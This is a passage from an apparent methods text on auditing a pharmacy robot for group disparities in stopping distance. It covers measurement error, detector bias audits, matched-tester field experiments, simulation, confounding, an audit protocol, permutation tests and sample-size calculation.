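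The average or median distance while the robot stands still avoids most of this problem, because errors in both directions cancel out. Speed is more sensitive to position errors. An error of 2 cm in each position gives an error of about 28 cm/s in a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart, which is nearly half the top speed of the robot in *RESONATE*. If the positions are a full second apart, the error falls to about 3 cm/s.

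An offset in one direction is worse than noise, especially if the investigators rely on the robot's own sensors. Suppose a robot is programmed to stop 100 cm from everyone, but its detector underestimates its distance from people in headscarves by 8 cm. It then stops 108 cm from them and logs 100 cm. The same error causes the disparity and keeps it out of the log, so collecting more data from those sensors won't reveal it.

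The measuring system should therefore be independent of the robot. Motion capture is the most accurate option, but participants in *RESONATE* had to wear a 33 by 30 cm frame of reflective markers round the neck. Ordinary customers won't wear one, and it might affect how well the robot detects people. The cameras also supplied the participants' positions to the robot. This suited a comparison of control software, but it meant that the robot could not detect some people less well than others. In an audit, the measuring system must not pass its data to the robot.

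In a shop, fixed cameras that record 3D video are more practical. Their software can be biased too, so the investigators should ask people from each group to stand on marked spots at known distances, and report the average error and its spread for each group. An 8 cm gap between groups is credible if the cameras err by 1 cm for everyone, but if they err by 1 cm for one group and 7 cm for the other, most of the gap may come from the cameras.

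### Audits of detectors and predictors

Research on driverless cars provides most of the evidence that such errors differ by group. In the early *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), researchers compared how well detectors found nearby pedestrians with different skin tones. The largest of the older audits is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, who tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. The miss rate is the percentage of people in the images whom the detector fails to find, here averaged over the eight detectors:

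| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Male | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Female | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The gap for children was large and appeared with every detector, probably partly because small figures are harder to detect. The gap for women appeared mainly at night. Overall, the detectors did not miss people with darker skin more often, and three of the eight missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. Newer detectors have since replaced most of those tested, but the results show that a single average can hide a gap that depends on the light.

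Later results suggest that gaps by gender and skin tone have stayed small. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested YOLO11, a widely used general detector, and found that it detected men slightly more often than women. In one set of photographs it detected people whom annotators had labelled White most reliably, and in another it detected people with darker skin tones more reliably than those with lighter ones. The direction of any skin-tone gap therefore seems to depend on the images, so investigators can't assume that their own cameras will show the same one.

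Posture also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a common setting, the detectors missed people with straight, parallel legs 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking stance, and people in side view 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for the eyes, ears or nose. These gaps remained when they left out small figures. Their audit did not compare social groups, but a pram or walker frame can hide a person's legs, so groups that use them more often may be harder to detect.

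The latest audit here, *PMMA*, compares people by mobility aid. Detectors had to find each person and identify the aid. Their average precision (maximum 100%) ranged from 35% to 72% for wheelchair users and from 5% to 14% for cane users. The detectors often classified cane users as pedestrians without an aid, which the test counts as an error even though a person was detected. The low scores therefore don't mean that a robot would overlook cane users. The measured distance between a robot and a cane user might still be accurate, but a robot that slows down only for people with mobility aids would often fail to slow down for cane users.

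Agents that predict people's movements can make further errors. *Mitigating out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems* (Xu and Wang, 2025) tested two families of prediction models on three datasets from driverless-car research. The models observed a pedestrian for half a second and predicted the next 1.5 seconds. With one model, the mean squared error was 23% higher for children than for adults in one dataset, 25% in another and 217% in the third. With a second model, it was 254% higher in the third dataset. Squaring exaggerates these gaps, and a 254% increase corresponds to a typical error about 1.9 times as large. Accuracy was similar for men and women.

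The evidence about children is weaker than it appears from those percentages. Only about 17 of the 1,835 pedestrians (0.9%) in the dataset with the largest gaps are children. Several comparisons between children and adults were not statistically significant, and in one dataset a model predicted adults' movements least accurately. The evidence about older people is stronger in two of the datasets. In the third, the models predicted older people's movements better than other adults', which Xu and Wang attribute mainly to chance.

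### Who decides which group a person belongs to

Comparing groups requires a group label for each person, and that label is also measured with error. The label can come from the person, from raters who look at them, or from software.

Raters who see roughly what the robot's camera sees can label people if the study asks how the robot reacts to the group cue. A scarf worn only to keep off the rain then counts as the cue. A study of whether Muslim customers get worse service can only use labels based on how the customers describe themselves.

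Li and colleagues had two people independently label the pedestrians' gender and age, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For gender, kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.87. With two groups of about equal size, 0.80 means that the raters agreed on about 90% of people. Even when raters agree, they may both have made the same mistake. For example, Xu and Wang suspect that annotators tend to label distant, unclear figures as adults.

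Software that classifies gender can be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), a model trained on a standard collection of faces recognised 79% of White women as women, but only 58% of women aged 60 to 69. An audit that used this model would count many older women as men.

Random labelling errors make a disparity look smaller. Suppose half of the pharmacy's customers belong to a group from which the robot keeps 108 cm, while it keeps 100 cm from the rest, and that 90% of the labels are correct in each group. Among the people labelled as members, 90% really are members and 10% are not:

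0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 100 = 107.2 cm

Among the people labelled as non-members, the proportions are reversed:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 108 = 100.8 cm

The true difference of 8 cm is measured as 6.4 cm. The measured difference shrinks further when the group is a minority. If only 100 of 1,000 customers belong to the group, 90 of them are labelled correctly, but 90 of the 900 non-members (10%) are wrongly labelled as members. Half of the people labelled as members are then non-members, and the measured difference falls to 3.9 cm.

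Investigators can correct for this if they know how accurate the labels are, for instance because some customers have described themselves. If the groups are the same size and the labels are 90% accurate, they divide both the observed gap and its margin of error by 0.8. The correction fails if the labelling errors are related to the robot's behaviour. A rater who knows what the robot is suspected of and sees it keep its distance may be more likely to think the customer is wearing a headscarf. Raters should therefore work from images that don't show the robot.

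Leaving out people who cannot be labelled creates another bias. In one of the image sets used in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, about 10% of the images had no skin-tone label. The detector's success rate was about three percentage points higher among people with a skin-tone label than among those with a gender label, apparently because people who are hard to label are also hard to detect.

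### What cut-offs hide

Many studies turn a distance or a delay into a yes-or-no outcome. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance*, simulated a restaurant robot whose customers differed in race, gender, age, disability and skin colour. One customer at a time asked for service, and the robot could walk or respond. Zhu and colleagues defined four kinds of issue:

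| Issue | What the robot does | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Fails to respond | No response |
| Quality | Responds from an inappropriate distance | Outside 1 to 1.5 m |
| Priority | Responds late | After more than 200 simulation steps |
| Risk | Comes dangerously close at any point | Under 0.5 m |

For each issue, the score is the difference between two probabilities, without its sign:

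|Pr(issue | customer in the group) − Pr(issue | customer not in the group)|

If the pharmacy robot always stopped 108 cm from customers in headscarves and 100 cm from everyone else, it would score zero for quality and risk, because both distances are within the accepted range. If its stopping distances varied with a standard deviation of 10 cm, it would stop closer than 1 m to about half of the customers without a headscarf, but to only 21% of those with one. The quality score would be 0.29, but the supposed problem would mostly affect the customers whom the robot approached more readily. Because the formula drops the sign, the score would not show which group was more affected.

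Zhu and colleagues' own results contain a difference that the cut-offs can hide. They report averages for behaviour that they classed as fair, racist, ageist or ableist, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Behaviour | Response distance | Response time in steps | Requests ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.78 m (0.76) | 81.76 (85.02) | 2.43% |
| Racist | 1.58 m (0.69) | 104.32 (89.21) | 4.36% |
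| Ageist | 1.28 m (0.32) | 124.93 (80.33) | 3.33% |
| Ableist | 1.89 m (0.78) | 61.05 (74.22) | 1.21% |

On average, the ageist behaviour took 43 steps longer than the fair behaviour, an increase of about half. A robot that took 82 steps to answer younger customers and 125 to answer older ones would still score zero for priority, because both times are under 200. The distances fit the cut-offs even less well, since the average for fair behaviour is outside the accepted range of 1 to 1.5 m while the average for ageist behaviour is inside it.

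The study is more useful as an example of measurement than as evidence about robots. All the encounters were simulated. Twenty-four volunteers judged the robot's behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 more judgements based on theirs to train a program that detects bias. They dropped sexism from the analysis because the simulated data contained none. They report that 35.7% of volunteers thought the robot responded badly to Black customers and that 21.4% chose ableism in another scenario. Neither percentage is possible with 24 answers, but both are possible with 14, so some volunteers may not have answered those questions.

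Averaging the four scores loses further detail, because the average can improve while one score gets worse. Zhu and colleagues penalised the robot during training whenever their program detected bias. With one learning method, this cut the average score from 0.104 to 0.082, but the risk score, which concerns dangerous closeness, rose from 0.079 to 0.147.

Cut-offs also discard information, so investigators need more visits to detect the same small difference in average distance. If distances follow a bell curve, they need about 57% more visits with a cut-off at the median than with the exact distances, and about four and a half times as many if only 5% of visits fall beyond the cut-off.

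Reports should therefore give the continuous measure first, with its sign and full distribution, and add a cut-off where crossing it changes what happens to the person. For example, if a wheelchair user needs 150 cm to turn and the robot leaves her only 140 cm on every third visit, she can't turn on those visits, even if the average is 155 cm.

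## Audit experiments with matched people

Accurate measurements can show that the pharmacy robot stopped 8 cm farther from customers in headscarves, but not that the headscarves were the reason. An audit experiment can also show the reason, by controlling who comes in, when they come and how they behave. According to Neumark and Rich's *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, researchers in 23 countries have run more than 80 field experiments on discrimination by employers and landlords since 2000. Some experiments used live testers and others used invented applications. US courts allow organisations that run such experiments to file discrimination claims based on the results, as Neumark notes in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

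### From recruiting testers to registering the plan

An experiment in the Milan metro resembles the pharmacy problem because it measured whether people kept their distance (Zhang, Gereke and Baldassarri, 2022, *Everyday discrimination in public spaces*). An Italian, Nigerian or Chinese tester sat near the end of a six-seat platform bench that passengers reached first, and the same Italian assistant always sat near the other end, so anyone who wanted a seat had to sit next to one of them. In 2018, 34.3% of Italian passengers sat next to an Italian tester in casual clothes and 22.0% next to a Nigerian one. In 2019, the figures were 30.1% and 22.4%. The figure for Chinese testers was 28.1%, too close to the Italian figure to indicate avoidance.

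Testers should be alike in everything the agent might respond to except the group cue. Zhang and colleagues used only young men, which made the groups more comparable but did not show how passengers would treat women or older people. They had ten testers, and sitting rates differed even between testers from the same group, so they acknowledge that other testers might have produced different results. Investigators should therefore recruit several people for each group. If the cue can be removed, like a headscarf, each tester can appear with and without it and serve as her own match.

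A script then fixes clothes, position, pace and words. The Milan testers' script was easy because they only had to sit still and ignore everyone. A tester who walks up to a robot can vary her speed, posture and gaze without noticing, so she needs more practice. Clothes can also carry meanings that the investigators did not intend. Zhang and colleagues suspected that passengers might avoid Nigerians because they took them for beggars, so on some days the testers wore business suits. People in an online survey judged the men in suits to be richer, but passengers were no more willing to sit next to them.

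Researchers draw lots to decide which tester appears when and where. Having testers take turns is riskier because, if a tester in a headscarf always follows one without, the robot may still be returning to its base each time she comes in. A better method is to divide the visits into blocks, such as one morning at one branch, and draw lots within each block so that every condition occurs equally often in every place and period.

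Ideally, neither the testers nor the people who code the results know the condition or what the investigators expect. The hats in Texas achieved this for the testers. By contrast, trainers in a prominent series of American job audits told their testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination", and the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that this might have led testers to behave in ways that produced the expected result. In Milan, the assistant on the bench coded most of the passengers' behaviour and could see who was sitting there. Recording whether somebody sits down requires little judgement, but deciding whether a passenger looks Italian requires more. The main analysis excluded passengers who did not look Italian, though the results were similar when Zhang and colleagues included them.

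Finally, the investigators publish their main measure and analysis before they collect data. Zhang and colleagues registered such a plan before the 2019 round and reported where they departed from it. For example, they aimed for about 4,500 observations but ran out of time and money at 3,241. Without a registered plan, readers cannot tell whether researchers stopped early because the money ran out or because they liked the result.

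### Six men at a crossing

The best-known audit of physical behaviour towards pedestrians took place in Portland, Oregon. For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) recruited three Black and three White men in their twenties, matched them for height and build, and dressed them in grey shirts and khaki trousers. The men took turns crossing a busy one-way street at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. A researcher sent each man to the kerb when the first cars released by an upstream light were about 90 m away. The man turned slightly towards the traffic, tried to make eye contact and waited for a driver to stop. Two observers out of the drivers' sight counted the cars that passed and timed his wait, and the researchers checked their notes against video.

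The analysis covers 88 crossings. The published article, *Racial bias in driver yielding behavior at crosswalks* (2015), counts 173 drivers, five more than the earlier report.

| Measure | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% | .53 |
| Average number of cars that passed | 0.98 | 2.02 | .02 |
| Two or more cars passed | 22.2% | 45.2% | .02 |
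| Average wait | 7.40 s | 9.79 s | .02 |

Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men, and the Black men waited 32% longer. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk. Both groups stayed on the kerb, so the experiment measured drivers' courtesy rather than their obedience to the law.

The gap arose mainly after the first car had failed to stop. Goddard and colleagues suggest that later drivers may have copied the driver ahead. The first car gives the cleanest comparison because its driver has not seen anyone else pass the pedestrian. But with 88 crossings, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more in how often the first car stopped.

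The design had weaknesses too. The men alternated instead of crossing in random order, and the observers could see who was crossing. With only three men in each group, one man's impatient stance could account for much of his group's average. Yet the analysis treated each man's 15 crossings as if they came from 15 different people. The researchers also dropped crossings in which another pedestrian joined the tester. The longer a man waits, the more likely somebody is to join him, so this rule tends to remove long waits and may have made the gap look smaller than it was.

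Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) randomised the order and added women in the follow-up, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*. They ran the experiment at another Portland crossing before and after the city painted stripes on it, with different testers each time. Before the painting, a car stopped in only 60 of 319 trials, and the first car stopped in only nine, too few to reveal much about race. Afterwards, a car stopped in 396 of 409 trials.

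At the painted crossing, the first car stopped for White pedestrians 59% of the time and for Black pedestrians 49% of the time (p = .05). The longer waits did not recur, and average waits for Black and White men and women all fell between 7.7 and 8.8 seconds. The clearest difference was in where cars stopped. Drivers went past the stop line, about 3 m before the crossing, in 71% of Black men's crossings and 48% of White men's. The figures were 67% for Black women and 45% for White women, although only one Black woman took part in that phase. The differences across all four groups had a p value below .001.

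The researchers would have reported a failure to replicate the original result if they had chosen waiting time as their only measure, but a large disparity if they had chosen stopping position. An investigator who measures a robot's distance, speed and delay has at least as many results to choose from, and so needs to make the main measure public in advance.

### Ten centimetres on the pavement

Dietrich and Sands (2023) used New York City's traffic cameras to measure how far pedestrians kept from Black and White men. According to *Research*, a summary of the experiment by The Journalist's Resource, two White men in their twenties stood talking near the middle of the pavement for several 15-minute intervals. Two Black men of similar height, weight, age and dress did the same at the same two sites in Manhattan. The 3,552 pedestrians who passed, 93% of whom did not appear to be Black, kept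 3.1 to 4.4 inches (8 to 11 cm) farther from the Black pair.

A gap of about 10 cm is close to the pharmacy robot's 8 cm, and the pedestrians did not know they were in an experiment. But there were only four bystanders, despite the large number of pedestrians. Pedestrians may have swerved because the Black pair gestured more widely or stood slightly farther apart. The way to settle this is to film several more pairs, rather than another 3,000 people walking past the same four men.

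Frese reanalysed the original data in *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative* (2025) and reproduced all the published results. Frese then removed outliers and calculated the margins of error in other ways, and the results held under many, but not all, of these alternatives. The finding therefore doesn't come from a calculation error, but its statistical significance depends partly on choices that other researchers might reasonably have made differently.

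Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"*, ran a similar experiment in Berlin using 3D video. Their bystanders were men of Middle Eastern descent in jalabiyas, long robes that some Muslims wear, and White men in jeans and T-shirts. Pedestrians kept about 15 cm farther from the men in robes on average, with estimates from different subsamples ranging from 1 to 25 cm. On some streets, they kept farther from the White men. Whether the overall gap was statistically significant depended on how the analysis accounted for similarities among pedestrians observed in the same place or session.

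The Berlin experiment supports the direction of the New York result more than its size. It also tested a different cue, since descent, religious dress and the shape of the clothes all changed together. The variation between streets matters most for the pharmacy chain. If the robot stays 20 cm farther from customers in headscarves than from other customers at one branch and comes 4 cm closer at another, the average is 8 cm farther, which describes neither branch. An audit should cover several branches and report each one separately.

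The meaning of distance also depends on the setting. Pedestrians in New York kept farther from Black men, while drivers in Portland stopped closer to them. Both behaviours may be worse treatment. Investigators should test for differences in both directions and decide beforehand what each would mean for the customer.

### What matching cannot remove

In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) argued that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists, an objection he had developed with Siegelman. Matched testers may differ on average in some trait that employers notice and researchers don't. Even if the averages are the same, the trait may vary more in one group than in the other.

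Neumark sets out both parts in a simple model, here in slightly different notation. An application has a visible value q, which the researchers make equal for everyone, and an unseen part u. The employer subtracts a penalty g from applicants in one group, and g is zero if there is no discrimination. If the outcome is a continuous quantity such as a wage offer, the average gap between the other group and this one is:

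g + (average u in the other group − average u in this group)

So the gap equals the penalty only if the unseen parts have the same average. Matching can make a small difference in u more important, because it removes the larger differences that would otherwise outweigh it.

The problem of unequal variation arises when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose employers interview anyone whose total seems to exceed 60 points. They impose no penalty on either group, and the unseen part averages zero in both. But employers' guesses about it vary with a standard deviation of 20 points for White applicants and 10 points for Black applicants. If the guesses follow a bell curve, the interview rates are:

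| Visible value of the application | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 31% | 16% |
| 70 points | 69% | 84% |

Researchers who sent out only weak applications would conclude that employers discriminated against Black applicants, and researchers who sent out only strong ones would conclude that employers discriminated against white applicants. An applicant worth 50 points gets over the bar only if the employer overestimates them, which happens more often with white applicants because employers' guesses about them vary more. That variation also means that white applicants worth 70 points are rejected more often, since only an underestimate can put them below the bar.

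Neumark responds by sending applications of both strengths and comparing how much the improvement helps each group. In the example, 20 more points move White applicants from 0.5 standard deviations below the bar to 0.5 above it, and Black applicants from one below to one above, which is twice the rise. If a point is worth the same to both groups, the guesses about Black applicants must vary half as much as those about White applicants. Halving the Black applicants' distances from the bar makes them equal to the White applicants' distances, so the estimated penalty is zero.

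The correction assumes that employers apply a cut-off, that the guesses follow a particular distribution, and that each qualification counts equally for both groups. Researchers can partly check the last assumption by varying several qualifications, which should all give the same ratio between the groups if the assumption holds.

Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten studies with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained after the correction. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. This does not mean that half of the discrimination disappeared, because estimating an additional quantity from the same data usually widens the margin of error. But a raw gap in callbacks is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems.

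Only the problem of unequal averages applies to the pharmacy robot's average stopping distance. If testers in headscarves happen to walk faster, their speed can produce a gap, but if their speeds merely vary more, the average distance stays the same as long as the robot's stopping distance changes in proportion to speed. Unequal variation matters again if investigators count visits on which the robot stopped closer than 1 m, or take the smallest distance in a noisy recording. It can also affect measures that look continuous, such as the wait at a crosswalk, which is measured in seconds but depends on a series of yes-or-no decisions by passing drivers.

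When a robot makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer help, investigators should test it at two or more levels of apparent need. If a robot helps 16% of mildly confused women in headscarves and 31% of other mildly confused customers, the women in headscarves get less help, whatever the reason. But the gap may differ for customers who look completely lost.

### What changes when the agent is a machine

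Each driver in Portland met one pedestrian once, but investigators can test a robot with the same person with and without a headscarf. Between visits, they can restart the robot, clear its memory and send it back to the same spot. If it learns from experience, they can also save a copy of its policy and reload it before each visit. Otherwise, a robot that remembered the tester from her first visit might treat her differently on the second for that reason alone.

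Repeated visits average out variation in the robot's own behaviour, but they do not replace a range of testers. A thousand visits by one woman would measure very precisely how the robot treats her, but it may treat other women differently.

A machine may also record what led to its decision. Neumark has to infer employers' assessments from the interviews they offer, but if a robot's manufacturer gives access, investigators can read the robot's estimates of how likely each customer is to need help and compare them directly.

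Researchers who study hiring answered doubts about live testers by sending written applications that were identical apart from the name. A simulator makes something similar possible for movement. The investigators build a scene in which a simulated customer walks through the door, run it once, then run it again with only her headscarf removed. For scene i, the effect of the headscarf is:

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

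Unlike a real visit, the simulation gives both distances for every scene, and their average difference is the causal effect of the simulated headscarf in those scenes. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose stopping distances vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 cm, while the effect of the headscarf varies with a standard deviation of only 2 cm. Fifty unrelated visits with a headscarf and fifty without would estimate the average effect with a standard error (typical error) of 2 cm. Fifty pairs would reduce this to about 0.3 cm.

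Matched simulation runs can differ in unintended ways because many simulators draw the random movements of everyone in a scene from one sequence of numbers. If the robot brakes a moment earlier when the person wears a headscarf, the simulator may use the numbers in a different order, and a bystander across the room may walk another way. Giving each simulated person a separate sequence prevents this, so bystanders move differently only if the robot does.

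Adding a headscarf also changes the outline of the head and its contrast with the wall. A third run with a woollen hat of the same colour and size helps show whether the robot is reacting to these changes or to something specific to headscarves. If it also keeps the extra distance from a person in the hat, it is probably reacting to a covered head in general. This would help identify the cause but would not excuse the gap, because women who wear headscarves every day would still get the extra 8 cm more often than other customers.

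### What simulated people fail to reproduce

Simulated people often react too little. Pu and colleagues' simulated children followed the same default walking rules as the adults, and a simulated customer may keep walking while a robot brakes hard in front of her. A real customer might step back, and the robot might then stop even farther away. Without such reactions, a simulation can be used to measure the robot's first response but not how the person and robot then respond to each other.

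Simulated people also look and move more alike than real people. A simulator may offer a few body shapes and one wheelchair, but nobody who leans on a shelf, drags a foot or carries a child on one hip. Loose cloth is hard to simulate, as is the way skin and fabric look under shop lighting or reflect laser pulses. A detector that fails on a black scarf against a dark shelf in a real shop may still work on the cleaner simulated image. Conversely, a detector trained on photographs may react to an artificial-looking face in a way it never would to a real one.

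Simulator results alone therefore don't prove whether customers experience a gap. The simulator is most useful for searching thousands of scenes for conditions worth testing and for identifying what triggers a gap. Live testers then have to confirm the findings. Investigators can check the simulator by recreating some live visits in it and comparing the stopping distances.

Investigators can also test a policy on recordings of real scenes. For example, they can use software to add a headscarf to a person in footage from the robot's own camera, then compare what the policy would do next with and without it. The lighting and the people are real, but the footage does not change with the policy's output. If the policy brakes, the next image still comes from a robot that kept moving. Replays are therefore better for testing single decisions than whole encounters.

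### Recordings of ordinary customers

The pharmacy already has recordings of its ordinary customers, which cost less than an audit and include far more people. But nobody drew lots for who wore a headscarf, or when. Suppose the robot ignores headscarves completely and stops 116 cm from everyone in quiet hours and 92 cm from everyone in busy ones. If two-thirds of visits by customers in headscarves fall in quiet hours, compared with one-third of other customers' visits, the averages are:

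| | Quiet hours | Busy hours | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headscarf | 116 cm | 92 cm | 108 cm |
| No headscarf | 116 cm | 92 cm | 100 cm |
| Difference | 0 cm | 0 cm | 8 cm |

The recordings contain the 8 cm gap, although the robot would treat any customer the same with or without a headscarf. Comparing visits within the same hours solves this problem in the example. But in a real shop, crowding can change from minute to minute, and customers in headscarves may come in with relatives more often or go to a different counter. Branches also differ in width and lighting.

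Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded circumstances. Neumark explains that early research on pay had the same weakness. Economists adjusted wages for the measures of productivity they had and attributed the remaining gap to discrimination, but the gap could equally have reflected differences in productivity that they had not measured. Random assignment does not require researchers to record every relevant circumstance. In Milan, Zhang and colleagues still adjusted for the number of people on the platform as a check, and their results did not change.

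Ordinary recordings show how a pharmacy's actual customers are treated, which an audit cannot. If customers in headscarves get 8 cm more because of the hours at which they shop, that difference is part of how the pharmacy serves them, and it may matter for a claim of indirect discrimination. The recordings also cover children, families and hurried regulars who would never volunteer as testers. An investigator can use them to choose the branches and hours for an audit, and to check that the testers' visits resemble normal ones.

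### A protocol for the pharmacy robot

The following plan uses 12 testers and four branches as an example. The right numbers depend on how much the robot's behaviour varies from person to person and from branch to branch.

1. Register the plan. The main measure is stopping distance, and the main comparison is headscarf against bare head for the same tester at the same branch, with differences in either direction counting. Delay and approach speed come second. The plan states the smallest gap that would be of concern, the number of visits, and what happens if the investigators fall short of it.

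2. Recruit 12 women of similar height and build. They should differ in skin tone and facial features, so that the result doesn't rest on one appearance. They learn that they are helping to test a robot, but not what the investigators measure or expect.

3. Dress and train them. All wear the same grey coat, dark trousers and flat shoes. On each visit a tester wears a headscarf, a woollen hat of the same colour, or nothing on her head. She walks at a practised pace to a mark on the floor, faces the robot with her arms at her sides, stands still until it stops, and asks for the same item in the same words.

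4. Draw lots for the order. Each tester makes three visits to each branch, one in each condition, in random order and within the same quiet period of the day. That gives 144 visits, 48 in each condition. An assistant starts a visit only when the area in front of the robot is clear. If another customer walks in later, the visit still counts, because dropping it would remove slow encounters more often than quick ones.

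5. Keep the robot the same. The software version stays fixed throughout the audit, and a technician who doesn't know the order of the conditions restarts the robot and clears its memory before each visit. Neither the branch staff nor the manufacturer knows the schedule.

6. Measure without seeing the cue. Independent ceiling cameras record positions on the floor, after the investigators have checked their error on marked spots in all three conditions. People who check the tracks see only two dots moving on a floor plan.

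7. Check the testers. A woman always knows whether she is wearing a headscarf, and she may walk more warily in it. The investigators compare her speed and path in each condition up to the moment when the robot begins to react. If they differ, the investigators report it and train the testers again before another round.

8. Rebuild the visits in a simulator and change only what is on the tester's head. If the gap appears there too, varying the colour and outline of the scarf may reveal the trigger. If it appears only in the shops, the simulator may be leaving something out, or the testers may have behaved differently in the headscarf.

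9. Publish the gap for every tester and every branch alongside the average, including visits that went wrong. After a software update, run the audit again with some new testers.

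## Testing one behaviour for a difference between groups

A finished audit of the pharmacy robot is a list of stopping distances, each with a tester, a branch, a session and a head covering. A small example contains most of what an analyst does with such a list. Six testers each visited one branch twice, once in a headscarf and once bare-headed, in an order decided by lot:

| Tester | Headscarf | Bare head | Difference |
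|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 cm | 101 cm | +11 cm |
| B | 97 cm | 92 cm | +5 cm |
| C | 121 cm | 107 cm | +14 cm |
| D | 104 cm | 106 cm | −2 cm |
| E | 118 cm | 105 cm | +13 cm |
| F | 96 cm | 89 cm | +7 cm |
| Average | 108 cm | 100 cm | +8 cm |

The estimated gap is 8 cm. The six differences have a standard deviation of 6 cm, so the standard error of their average is 6 / √6, or about 2.4 cm. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.7 to 14.3 cm. The multiplier is 2.57 rather than 1.96, the value for a large sample, because six differences give only a rough estimate of how much such differences vary. If investigators repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

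An analyst who ignored the pairing between the six headscarf visits and the six bare-headed ones would get an interval from −4 to 20 cm. The robot gives tester C more room than tester F whatever they wear, and taking the difference between each woman's two distances removes that variation.

### Reshuffling labels as the lottery could have dealt them

The interval assumes that the testers' differences roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only six testers. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. It compares the observed difference with those obtained by reshuffling the group labels as the design allows. If the headscarf has no effect on the robot, tester A would have got 112 cm on one visit and 101 cm on the other whichever visit the headscarf was assigned to, and the 112 cm came from the headscarf visit only because of the lottery.

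1. Calculate the observed average difference, +8 cm.

2. Swap the labels on one tester's two visits, which reverses the sign of her difference. Each of the six testers can be swapped or left alone, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relabellings, all equally likely under the lottery.

3. Calculate the average difference for each of the 64.

4. Count those at least as far from zero as 8 cm, in either direction.

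There are four:

| Testers swapped | Average difference |
|---|---|
| None (the real data) | +8.0 cm |
| D only | +8.7 cm |
| Everyone | −8.0 cm |
| Everyone except D | −8.7 cm |

The p value is 4 / 64, or .06. A t-test gives .02 because it assumes, as the interval does, that the differences follow a bell curve. With so few testers, the permutation test is safer, but it limits how small the p value can be. With six pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p value is 2 / 64, or .03. With five it is .06, so an audit with five testers could never reach the conventional .05 threshold, however large the gap.

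Shuffling all twelve distances freely would be a mistake, because most of the resulting relabellings give some testers two headscarf visits and others none, which could not have happened. Of the 924 ways to label six of the twelve visits "headscarf", 162 give a gap of 8 cm or more in either direction, for a p value of .18.

Free shuffling errs in the opposite direction when testers cannot change the cue. In the first Portland experiment, shuffling the 88 crossings one by one would ignore that only six men made them. To draw conclusions about Black and White pedestrians in general, an analyst has to move each man's crossings as a block, and there are only 20 ways to divide six men into two groups of three. The smallest possible two-sided p value is 2 / 20, or .10, so no result from those six men could have been significant on this test.

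*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) gives a general method for such designs. The analyst draws the data as a tree, for instance with pharmacy branches at the top, then testers, then visits, and marks at each fork whether the parts below may be swapped. Parts may be swapped only if they have the same size and structure. The total number of possible rearrangements is the product of the numbers at each fork. When there are too many to work through, a random sample is enough. The restrictions on swapping can make a true gap harder to detect.

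The full audit of 12 testers and four branches produces 48 pairs of visits, one for each tester at each branch. Swapping the labels within each pair separately tests whether the headscarf mattered on any of these visits by these women. But if the headscarf gets some women much more room and others less, another 12 women might give quite a different average, and separate swaps ignore that uncertainty. To generalise to other women, the analyst should reverse the signs of all four of a tester's differences together, an example of what *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls whole-block exchangeability. This leaves 2¹² = 4,096 relabellings, which is enough for the test.

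Restricting which observations can be swapped can also make a p value invalid, even when the restriction seems sensible, such as swapping only visits that took place at similar levels of crowding. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) warns that this can happen even when all the observations are interchangeable, and gives an example with an extreme rate of false positives. For restrictions based on distance, the paper offers a repair that combines two permutations, each moving observations at most half as far. It is simpler to use only the swaps that the original lottery could have produced.

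### How many encounters and how many testers

Before the audit, investigators need to know how many visits will reveal a gap that matters. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a p value below .05 if the true gap is the one they care about. For a gap d, a standard deviation σ and independent encounters in two separate groups, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

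The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 8 cm and σ = 25 cm, n is 154.

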